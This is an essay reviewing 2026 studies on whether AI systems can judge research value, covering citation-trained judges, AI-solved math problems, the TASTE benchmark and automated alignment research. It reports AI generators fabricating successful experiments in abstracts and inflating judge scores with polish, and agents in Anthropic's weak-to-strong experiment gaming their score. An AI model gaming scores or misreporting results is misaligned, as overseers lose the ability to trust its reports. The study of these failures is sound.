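*FAME* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of following a trend. The researchers tried to predict the impact of papers in three fast-moving areas of machine learning, as measured by citations, software popularity and online attention. Their system estimates the direction in which a topic is moving and gives higher scores to papers further along in that direction. Its predictions had an average rank correlation above 0.5 with the papers' eventual impact, much higher than a small version of Tong and colleagues'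 judge achieved.

FAME learned from impact totals collected at the end of the study, which a real forecaster would not have, so its measured accuracy is probably too high. Even so, if a topic's momentum predicts impact so well, impact must depend partly on joining a trend, and a problem that nobody has studied has no momentum to measure.

Citations may become a worse guide to which research matters as language models write more papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) showed models 30 papers at a time and let them cite no more than ten. Every model concentrated its citations on a few papers, and some papers were never cited despite appearing dozens of times. Human experts showed no comparable effect. A judge trained on citations from a literature with many model-written papers would partly learn other models' citation patterns.

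### Questions missing from the record

These judges are trained on problems that people chose to study, so they have to extrapolate to problems with no papers, which have no citation record or journal tier. This is a selection problem, because even the least-cited paper in the data answers a question that somebody thought worth the effort. For example, it is obvious to a person that counting the commas in a city library has little value, but nobody has published such a count, so training on published work gives a judge little basis for learning this.

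Selection can also hide valuable questions. Some are missing from the data because researchers avoided them for bad reasons, and others appear in it as failures. Before anyone followed up C1orf106, the gene strongly linked to ulcerative colitis, its citation record would have made it look not worth studying. A judge that reproduces such records more accurately also reproduces more of the neglect. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to match later papers, which has the same drawback.

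Defenders of these judges reasonably reply that every large topic once had no papers, and that the data include the first papers on topics that later grew. FTO, C9orf72 and PALB2, for example, are famous genes that were once obscure. If early papers on such topics have something in common, a model could learn it and use it to assess a question with no papers at all.

Two lines of research come close to testing this. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) trains a model to predict how many citations a pair of concepts will attract once papers connect them. The average for its highest-ranked pairs was more than a thousand times the average for all 10 million pairs. But the overall average was only 0.029 citations, presumably because most pairs never attracted any research, so the ratio is less impressive than it sounds. The model can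 also identify promising pairs whose individual concepts have few citations.

*Bridging Concepts* (Shin and Whang, 2026) includes a harder test with emerging concepts that did not appear in the training data. Language-model agents design and calculate features of each pair of concepts, and the system then predicts whether connecting the two will have a high impact. It did better than earlier forecasting methods. But it predicts what will happen if researchers connect the concepts, so the test still covers only connections that somebody thought worth making.

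### A test on first papers

A test that could settle the matter would pair the first paper on a topic that later grew large with the first paper, from the same field and month, on a topic that did not. The judge would see each paper's research question but not its results. It could learn only from papers and citations that existed before either paper appeared. Its underlying language model would also have to predate both papers, since a newer model's training data might reveal which topic grew.

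If the judge chose correctly about as often as it does with ordinary papers, and more often than a forecast based on the growth of neighbouring topics, the defenders would be right that it had learned something useful about unstudied questions. If it did no better than guessing, its success elsewhere must depend on clues from an established literature.

Passing that test would show only that the judge can predict growth. To test whether it can recognise valuable work that the field has neglected, experimenters would need papers that researchers ignored for decades and later found useful, sometimes called sleeping beauties. They would train the judge on citations from the years of neglect, then have it compare each of these papers with an equally ignored one that never proved useful. A judge that had learned only the field's preferences would not be expected to favour the sleeping beauty.

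A model with high accuracy on balanced pairs would still leave a long list to check, because few new topics turn out to matter. If 1% of them do, a filter that keeps 80% of those and 20% of the rest would produce a list in which only 3.9% of the topics matter.

### Generators that learn to please the judge

Developers can use a judge to train a system that proposes ideas. Tong and colleagues had a model write eight ideas for a follow-up to a given paper. Their judge compared each idea with the other seven, and the idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

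The trained generator's ideas beat the untrained version's in 81.5% of comparisons for the larger model and 76.5% for the smaller one. But three language models picked the winners by judging which idea would receive more citations, the same criterion the judge used in training. The result shows that several models make similar judgments. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no person rated the ideas or carried them out.

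One example shows what such a judge may reward. The starting paper argued that a common way of training language models to reason rarely takes them beyond what they could already do. The trained generator proposed rewarding a model for exploring answers it was unsure about. Gemini 3 Pro preferred this idea partly because it was "better-branded", and another model preferred it because researchers tend to adopt and cite changes to the reward more quickly. These reasons may predict citations well, but they are weak evidence that the idea is valuable. Both versions of the generator also wrote abstracts reporting successful experiments that never took place.

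Regression to the mean already affects anyone who picks the highest-scoring idea. If true value and the judge's error vary equally and independently, on average half of the winner's lead is error. Training a generator on the judge's scores makes this worse, because the generator gradually produces more of whatever the judge overrates.

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this. They trained separate judges on the ratings of two doctoral students and three language models, then used each judge to train a generator. They expected the generators to raise their scores with polished wording, repackaged literature and unsupported claims of completed experiments. To discourage this, one model rewrites every idea in neutral language before the judge scores it, and another deducts points for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work or proposing a study that is hard to carry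 out.

The deductions were essential. Gu and colleagues trained one generator with the deductions and one of the judges, which had learned from the ratings of GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. They trained a second generator with the same judge but no deductions, and Terra itself chose the first generator's ideas over the second's in 69 of 76 comparisons. A third generator, trained with the deductions but no judge, did better than the second, losing to the first in 51 of 76 comparisons.

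Language models' ratings were also a poor substitute for the students' own. A judge trained on the second student's ratings predicted that student's choices 80% of the time, and a judge trained on the first student's ratings reached 75%. The three judges trained on language models' ratings reached only 46–62%. One student preferred their own generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a much older model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. Both results could easily happen by chance.

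## What mathematics shows about open problems and obscure ones

A false proof stays false however well it is worded, whereas polished wording can raise a research proposal's score with a model judge. Mathematicians can check a solution line by line, and software can do the same if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean. Mathematicians also publish lists of open problems, so an AI system can start work without first finding a question. Researchers can therefore assess how well AI systems solve problems separately from how well anyone chose the problems.

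### A list of Erdős's questions

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. He offered money for answers to many of them, from $10 or $25 up to thousands of dollars for those he considered important or difficult. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved. By the end of October 2025, his website listed 1,105 problems and labeled 685 of them "open".

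That month, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems, but all ten already had published solutions. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he personally knew of no paper with an answer. Finding the solutions was still useful. In their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list the ten as problems whose solutions the model located in the literature, along with ten others on which it found published progress. They add that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on Erdős problems that were already solved.

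Others soon made the same mistake. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. In early January, the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

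Such false gaps are common among AI successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallies AI activity on the Erdős problems. In about three in ten cases where AI did most of the work and nobody knew of comparable literature beforehand, somebody found some afterwards. The share is probably much lower for the database as a whole, because a problem that a model can solve quickly is easier than most, and somebody is more likely to have solved it before.

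### Obscurity and difficulty

In January 2026, a team of 24 researchers led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 problems labeled "open" in the database. Human experts evaluated the answers that passed an automated screening. The team resolved 13 problems. According to the paper's abstract, five of the solutions appear to be new and eight were already in the literature, though Quanta Magazine gives the split as four and nine.

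The DeepMind team concluded that these problems had remained open because they were obscure rather than difficult. That is plausible for the 13, most of which weren't open. But they are little evidence about the other 687, because a system that can solve only easy problems would leave any hard ones unsolved. *From Solvers to Research* points out that 13 out of 700 is also not a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include answers from the literature and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open.

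A separate DeepMind team reported in May that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent worked only on problems that somebody had already written in formal logic.

Even a correct and new solution may not be worth much. Problem 333 was not particularly important, though Barreto and Price cared about being the first to solve one with AI alone. Bloom had hoped from the start that modern techniques would clear away many of the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". On that view, solving an obscure problem is useful partly because it shows that the problem did not belong in the core. Some people now post proofs of 100 to 200 pages that they had an AI system write and check. Bloom is less happy about these and expects nobody to read them.

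Describing a problem as open can also make a model treat it as harder than it is. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little headway when told that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. An agent may therefore give up on a problem it could have solved if the problem is described as open.

### Famous problems

By the end of 2026, AI systems had solved prominent problems as well as obscure ones. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős proposed in 1946 that the maximum number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that are exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*, and most mathematicians believed him. The model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem before. Mathematicians soon used related techniques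 to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers.

The unit distance problem and Problem 333 had the same label in the same database. Both were listed because Erdős was famous, but only work on the unit distance problem produced a method that other mathematicians quickly used.

On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly looking for exceptions to careless conjectures. The average result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

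The 372 problems include 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems, which the website ProofAtlas compiled using language models. If all 500 were among the 4,000, the model got results on 18% of them and 8% of the rest. If OpenAI posed fewer of the 500, the difference was larger. The model's successes were therefore not confined to neglected problems, and the January search may have succeeded mostly on obscure ones because the system wasn't yet good enough for the others. The difference doesn't prove that important problems are easier, since OpenAI may have put more effort into them, and famous problems come with more partial results to build on.

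On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Hamming's definition of importance includes tractability, so by that definition many of these problems became important only in 2026.

### Counting mentions

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best overall measure of this change. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Within six months, 32 of the top 100 were resolved by AI or with heavy help from it. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

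Mention counts have some advantages as a measure of importance. Papers mention a problem before anyone solves it, so the count doesn't depend on who solves it or how well they publicise the solution. Mathematicians also often mention a problem because their own work depends on it. For example, many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof would make all of them unconditional.

But mention counts, like citation counts, are higher for older problems and those in large fields. They are also higher for difficult problems, which stay open longer. A problem that 50 papers a year mention for ten years collects 500 mentions, while one that ten papers a year mention for 60 years collects 600. An important question answered within a year of being posed never ranks high. A catchy name and a simple statement also raise the count, because they make a problem easy to mention in an introduction.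 Counting only the theorems that assume a conjecture would better measure how much depends on it, but would miss problems whose value lies in the methods needed to solve them.

These faults matter little for djbinder's main finding, which is about how fast AI is solving problems that mathematicians care about. They matter much more if an agent uses mentions to choose what to work on. Overlooked problems have few mentions by definition, so the ranking can't distinguish them from worthless ones.

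### Who chose the problems

In nearly all these cases, people had already decided the problem was worth solving. The table shows where the problems came from in four large efforts, including *Bolzano* (2026), a system that attempts questions from research papers.

| Effort | What the system tried | Result | Who posed the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 problems | 13 resolved, most already in the literature | Erdős |
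| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 problems | 9 solved | Erdős |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 problems | 372 full or partial results | Mathematicians in most areas of the subject |
| *Bolzano* | 3,800 attempts | A few hundred solutions | The papers' authors |

Individuals who use chatbots to attempt open problems choose them in much the same way. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) describes the usual method, with some irony, as finding an open problem that a respected mathematician liked enough to publicise, pasting it into a model, adding some encouragement and waiting an hour or two. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted papers, found that the open problems these papers claimed to solve overlapped substantially with existing online collections, most visibly Bloom's.

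People also shaped the wording of the problems. Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. A slight change in wording can turn a deep problem into a trivial one. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) is a collection of open problems that relied heavily on AI agents to find candidates and check their status. Its reviewers rejected one version of Vaught's conjecture, a famous problem in logic, because it follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis, a standard extra assumption about the sizes of infinite sets. They also removed a group theory problem because its answer was already in the literature.

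*Bolzano* comes closest to finding its own problems, because software extracts the questions from papers. But each question still had an author who thought it worth writing down, much like the explicit gaps that literature-review systems collect. The researchers sent the solutions to those authors, some of whom plan to include them in revised versions of their papers. This test of value is sensible and easy to run, since the person who asked a question is well placed to judge whether the answer is useful. A count of the authors who weren't interested would make it more informative.

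The successes of 2026 are therefore strong evidence that AI systems can solve important problems, and very weak evidence that they can find them.

### Models' judgments of interest

A model could in principle supply this judgment itself. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) tested whether models and people find the same mathematical problems interesting. They asked 63 people with some college mathematics to think about contest problems for at least a minute each, then rate them from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. Twelve models rated the same problems, usually 20 times each.

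The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. Average ratings from one half of the people accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models did about as well as anyone could expect. But the set had only 18 problems, and one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", probably made agreement easier because almost anyone should find it dull.

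The models differed more from people in how closely their interest ratings followed their difficulty ratings. Difficulty accounted for 47% of the variation in a typical person's interest ratings, but at least 90% for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because averaging many answers from a model removes noise that remains in one person's ratings. Still, an agent that relied on such a model to find interesting problems would mostly find hard ones.

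Models also failed to reproduce the variety of human opinion. The researchers measured how many points, on average, one set of ratings would have to move to match another. Ratings from two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart, while GPT-5's were 21.2 points from the human ratings. Mistral 7B, a small and much weaker model, came closest at 12.4. Being better at solving problems evidently doesn't bring a model's ratings of interest closer to people's.

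The study shows little about judging research problems. Contest problems have known answers, and their writers intend them to be enjoyable, which is different from being important. The study also surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They are far better at such problems than the first group, but they aren't choosing what a field should work on either.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) comes closer to the real task. Models from four families compare pairs of problems from a pool of 1,273, and a statistical model combines their judgments into a ranking, which ProofAtlas says is not an expert consensus. But the definition of importance includes historical fame and broad recognition, so a model could do well by remembering which problems mathematicians talk about. The ranking would be of little use to an agent assessing a problem that nobody talks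 about.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems sorted into tiers of significance, mostly on the advice of an editorial board of mathematicians. Models' judgments could be compared with these ratings. A good test would use problems that specialists have rated in this way but that papers seldom mention, so that models would have to assess each problem's content and could recall little about its reputation.

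### Solving as a proxy for understanding

Some mathematicians think lists of famous problems have become a worse guide to value now that AI can solve them. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's highest honour. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights, and other mathematicians would then study and simplify the solution until it could go into a textbook. If companies treat the problems as a benchmark and rush out answers, the solutions may arrive without new insights or this later work.

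If the medallists are right, a problem's importance depends partly on how people expect to solve it. Erdős and others may have valued a problem mostly for what mathematicians would learn while trying to solve it. In that case, the answer alone is worth less than the problem's place on a famous list suggests.

Gowers (2026), a fellow medallist, gives the best reply in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*. He agrees that people learn a great deal from trying to solve problems. As a boy he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him years later. But he denies that understanding is the right goal for everyone. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others seek understanding so that they can solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he doesn't want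 to tell many of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament is wrong.

Gowers's reply is convincing about what mathematicians want, but it leaves most of the medallists' practical worry unanswered. Even someone who mainly wants solutions will usually need to understand them to solve the next problem. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. One is a method for computing Fourier transforms, a basic tool of signal processing, in time proportional to *n*(log *n*)^0.9999999999999 instead of *n* log *n*. For a billion data points, the two formulas differ by less than one part in a trillion. Aaronson still expects the results to lead to many new things, some of them practical, if the relevant mathematicians come to understand the ideas.

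The unit distance problem shows that this can happen quickly. Mathematicians simplified the model's proof and improved on its result within weeks. But they can't give every result that much attention. Having two specialists spend a month on each of the 372 would take 62 person-years.

Somebody therefore has to choose which solutions deserve the effort. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, welcomes this in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), arguing that it may force mathematicians to confront what is worth understanding. When solutions are easy to produce, picking the wrong problem wastes less effort, but mathematicians have many more answers to choose from.

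## What this means for automating alignment research

Mathematicians could give AI systems a list of problems and check the answers, but alignment researchers can rarely do either. Even so, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes automating this research as a leading plan for making very powerful AI systems safe. The plan is for agents to start by writing code, running experiments and designing tests, then take over more of the research as they improve. People would set the research directions at first, but agents would eventually propose those too.

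### Why a bad choice of problem is hard to notice

Much of alignment research concerns AI systems that don't exist yet. Even once they exist, nobody can safely put an advanced system where it could cause serious harm to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside a model, or "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a fault. Someone then has to judge how much the substitute reveals about the system that matters, because an experiment can give a clear result about the substitute but little useful information about that system.

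*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by how people check it. "Number-go-up" work succeeds if a measurement improves. "Normal science" includes ordinary experiments and mathematics, which people have a good record of evaluating. People mostly have to check "conceptual research", like philosophy or speculation about the future, by thinking about it, and their record of evaluating it is much weaker. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research under normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating that work.

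Deciding whether to do a project can require conceptual reasoning even when the project itself is experimental. For example, researchers can test whether a training method makes a small model lie less, but they have to rely mostly on argument to judge whether the result will help with a far more capable model, built differently three years from now.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if human judgment of the result is systematically flawed. They count steering a body of research among the important tasks that are both, because it means judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Scientists have often made such judgments badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and physicists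 gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905. Experiments exposed that mistake, but a mistake in alignment research may come to light only after a company has released a dangerous system.

A badly chosen problem is usually less harmful than a false result, because it wastes effort without misleading anyone. But if nobody studies one way a system could go wrong, the evidence for its safety may contain no errors and look complete even though it leaves out that danger.

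The lack of papers on an alignment question is weak evidence about whether the question is important. The field is young, so most of its questions have no papers, important or not. Suppose 10% of questions are important, and that 90% of the important ones and 95% of the unimportant ones are unstudied. The likelihood ratio is 0.95, so learning that a question is unstudied lowers the chance that it is important from 10% to 9.5%. These numbers are invented, but the ratio will be close to 1 in any field that has barely started. Much alignment work also appears on forums and company blogs, which a search of journals would miss.

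### TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models can choose between alignment projects. The team began with 93 proposals that researchers had presented to Anthropic's Fellows Program, in which fellows spend four months on an empirical safety project. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some of its own. One of the questions was what research would help if a system's defences kept scoring well in tests while new attacks got through in real use.

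The model wrote 80 proposals for each of 45 questions. Several rounds of selection, mostly by models, cut these to three per question, or 135 in all. The selection favoured proposals that resembled the human ones. Baig and colleagues thought this improved quality but reduced novelty, so the set probably contains few of the odd ideas that someone looking for neglected problems would want.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, four to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and reported their confidence. Then they discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for reading and scoring, and another four for discussion.

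Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time, so discussion alone did not increase agreement. But when a researcher felt strongly confident after a discussion, others agreed 68% of the time, up from 59% for confident judgments beforehand. The 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, so it is uncertain by roughly 12 percentage points either way.

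A model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings. In 21%, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone did not know of earlier work. More time and a better search would presumably fix the last two problems, but people who expect different results or value different things could go on disagreeing for years.

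For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had confidently scored at least two points apart, and treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They estimate that other researchers would agree with it 77% of the time. Of the 19 models they tested, Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%.

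### How large the gap is

The 77% figure applies to unusually clear cases and depends on how the researchers built the set. For many pairs, nobody else had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares one person's score of one proposal with another person's score of the other. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement. But four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without them, 52 pairs remain, on which people reached about 70% and Fable 62%, leaving a gap less than half the original size. One researcher also supplied the correct answers for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the test partly measures how well models predict that person's opinions.

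The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models, because the researcher who set each answer had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model judged alone. A discussion among several models might have helped, but Baig and colleagues did not try one.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so Fable's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Fable's 60% was also the highest of 19 scores, and if all 19 models had guessed independently, the highest score would still be about 60% on average.

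Some evidence suggests that Fable was doing more than guessing. It improved from 48% to 60% as the researchers let it reason for longer, and it reached 58% when it scored each proposal without seeing the alternative. But these results all come from the same 92 pairs, so they are not independent evidence. The test also predates newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so its scores for last summer's models may already be out of date.

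### Order, prompts and importance

Many models' answers depended partly on which proposal came first. Reversing the order changed the worst-affected model's stated probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points. Fable's changed by about 4 points, no more than when it received the same pair twice in the same order. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities across the two orders, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate.

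The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Both the models and the researchers were told that every proposal answered its question well enough and that they should concentrate on the quality of the idea. Yet when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions.

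| Pairs of proposals | Fable 5, questions shown | Fable 5, questions hidden | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question (18 pairs) | 31% | 47% | 82% |
| Different questions (74 pairs) | 69% | 61% | 76% |

Fable's 69% is the most relevant result for choosing problems, because two proposals for different questions differ in the problem as well as the method. The gap between it and the researchers' 76% could be chance. But it is also the best of Fable's four results, and the model's score was again near 60% when the questions were hidden. The 18 pairs on the same question are too few for a precise estimate, but hiding the question helped all five models that Baig and colleagues examined most closely, by an average of 17 percentage points.

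They also asked these five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The table shows how strongly those ratings correlated with the models' own choices and with the researchers' choices. A negative correlation means proposals with higher ratings tended not to be chosen.

| What the model rated | Correlation with its own choices | Correlation with researchers' choices |
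|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models mostly chose the proposal they rated as more important, but their importance ratings were only weakly related to the researchers' preferences. Their novelty ratings would have predicted those preferences much better, but the models did not use them when choosing. An agent that selected projects by its own importance ratings would often pick ones that the people it works for would not.

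This is weaker evidence that the models misjudge importance, because the researchers scored overall quality and were not asked to rate importance separately. They may have given novelty too much weight, especially since the lowest grade in the scoring guide was "typical LLM idea". Where a model's judgment of importance differed from theirs, the model could sometimes have been right.

### What a better judge is worth

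A judge's accuracy determines how much its choices improve on chance. Suppose the better of two projects is worth *b* and the worse one *w*. Choosing at random gives (*b* + *w*)/2 on average, and always choosing correctly gives *b*. A judge that is right with probability *p* gives *pb* + (1 − *p*)*w*. Its share of the possible gain over random choice is

*[pb + (1 − p)w − (b + w)/2] ÷ [b − (b + w)/2] = 2p − 1*

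Fable picks the better project 60% of the time and the researchers 77%, which gives them 20% and 54% of the possible gain over choosing at random. For example, if the better project is worth 3 and the worse one 1, random choices average 2, Fable's choices 2.2, the researchers' 2.54, and perfect choices 3.

The formula assumes that a judge is equally accurate whether the projects differ a little or a lot. A judge that errs mainly when the projects are close in value captures more than 2*p* − 1, because those errors lose little value.

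It also treats one researcher's preference as the truth. If that preference is itself right only with probability *q*, and the judge's errors are unrelated to the researcher's, then

*2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)*

If the researchers who set the answers and those who checked them were equally accurate, 77% agreement implies that 2*q* − 1 is the square root of 0.54, or about 0.73. People would then have captured 73% of the possible gain and Fable 27%. Both figures rise, but their ratio stays the same.

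By the same reasoning, people do poorly on ordinary pairs. When two researchers agree only 53% of the time, each captures about 24% of the possible gain, roughly what Fable captured on the clear cases. The case for human choice in TASTE therefore depends on proposals differing noticeably in quality and on researchers knowing when they are sure.

### Using published papers as the standard

Expert judgments are slow to collect, and Baig and colleagues note that other researchers have measured taste by citations instead. In one small experiment, three leading models from 2025 read the core ideas of 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and predicted how the papers would rank by how fast they gathered citations. All three did poorly. When one model could read each paper's introduction and methods, its ranking correlated at 0.525 with the actual ranking, but introductions often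 hint at how well a method worked.

The experiment had no human comparison, so a low score doesn't show that models are worse at this than people. Its papers also came from one crowded area, mostly concerned with making models better at mathematics and programming, where citations reflect what other developers can quickly reuse. Models trained to predict citations will also rate that kind of work highly. This is a bigger problem for safety research, where the most valuable result may be a warning that few people build on.

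A second experiment did use alignment papers. It showed seven models only the main finding from each of four 2026 papers and asked them to predict the rest of the experiments. With up to 64 guesses at a time, the models together recovered all eight hidden findings from one paper but only two of seven from another. Results varied more between papers than between models, and on each of the four papers Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well on average as the newer Fable 5.

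In the hardest paper, the five findings that no model recovered concerned a training technique that the main finding did not mention. Connecting the two was a good idea, but so were some of the models' other suggestions, such as checking whether somebody who knew nothing about a model's training could discover what triggered its bad behaviour. The test gives no credit for proposing a different sensible experiment, and tests based on later research have the same problem.

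Critics found technical faults too. The check for memorised papers flagged two models as remembering a paper published after their training data ended, so it had probably picked up false claims of recognition. Four papers and four runs per setting also give little basis for ranking the models. Because each model began with a finding that people had already made, the experiment tests how well it plans the rest of a project, but not whether it would have started that project, a decision that TASTE at least approximates.

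### Nine agents and a score

Agents do much better once people have chosen the problem and a way to measure progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for future systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The agents tried to raise a single number:

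*performance gap recovered = (strong model's score after teaching − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)*

A result of 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap between these levels. The agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, sharing findings on a forum and sending their ideas to a server that returned a score. They recovered 0.97 of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

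The best method also worked on new tasks, recovering 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in programming. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This early trial tested only one method, so it doesn't show that the approach fails at scale. Anthropic suspects that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

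They also cheated. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to give that answer, ignoring the teacher. In a task to judge whether code was correct, an agent ran the code and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but could do so only because its researchers knew what the score was supposed to measure.

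People made nearly all the decisions about what to study. They picked the problem, the score, the two models and the data. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internals. Without these hints, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered under 0.69 of the gap, a little less than three times the human result. In that comparison, a few words of human direction increased the recovered share by more than a quarter of the whole gap.

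Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. The agents did not have to decide whether weak-to-strong supervision deserved 800 hours of work, or whether a higher score would help people supervise systems smarter than they are. So the experiment provides good evidence that agents can search for methods, but almost none about whether they can choose which problems to work on.

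### Volume as a replacement for taste

Anthropic suggests that running many experiments could make up for poor taste. If agents can run them cheaply, they may find by brute force what a researcher with excellent judgment would have thought of, and may succeed in directions the researcher would have abandoned. The argument is persuasive for small experiments like those in *rTaste*, which cost about $3 each.

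Trying ideas by brute force works only if the results show which ones succeeded. When good ideas are rare, even a fairly accurate test can pass more bad ideas than good ones, and running ten times as many experiments doesn't change the proportion. Anthropic similarly concludes that the main bottleneck could become checking results rather than thinking of ideas.

Choosing problems is a harder case, because running an experiment doesn't show whether its question was important. The nine agents could have tried many more methods without learning whether they were working on the right problem.

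Another hope is that taste will improve as models become more capable. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers, but TASTE shows no clear trend so far. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, and Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 51%. The margins of error are wide enough that the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that models' rapid progress on problems that come with a score will carry over to problems without one, as some people expect. Models perform well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but people can usually recognise good writing, so their feedback is a reliable training signal. People giving feedback on research directions are often wrong. Training a model on an easier task, such as predicting experimental results, might still improve its judgment of directions. But to check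 whether it had, researchers would need a good way to evaluate directions, or a much better theory of how skills transfer between tasks.

### The case for delegating anyway

Carlsmith's main argument for automation is that if AI speeds up the development of more capable systems, a small number of slow human researchers may not finish the alignment work in time. On this view, waiting until agents have excellent taste could be more dangerous than using agents with mediocre taste.

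He would begin with experimental alignment research, which people can check fairly well, and use much of it to improve the methods for checking everything else. For instance, agents could test whether AI assistance helps people judge research they couldn't evaluate alone, or study how models behave on tasks that differ from their training. People could keep their role by reviewing the research while the agents continue working, and stepping in only when they see a problem.

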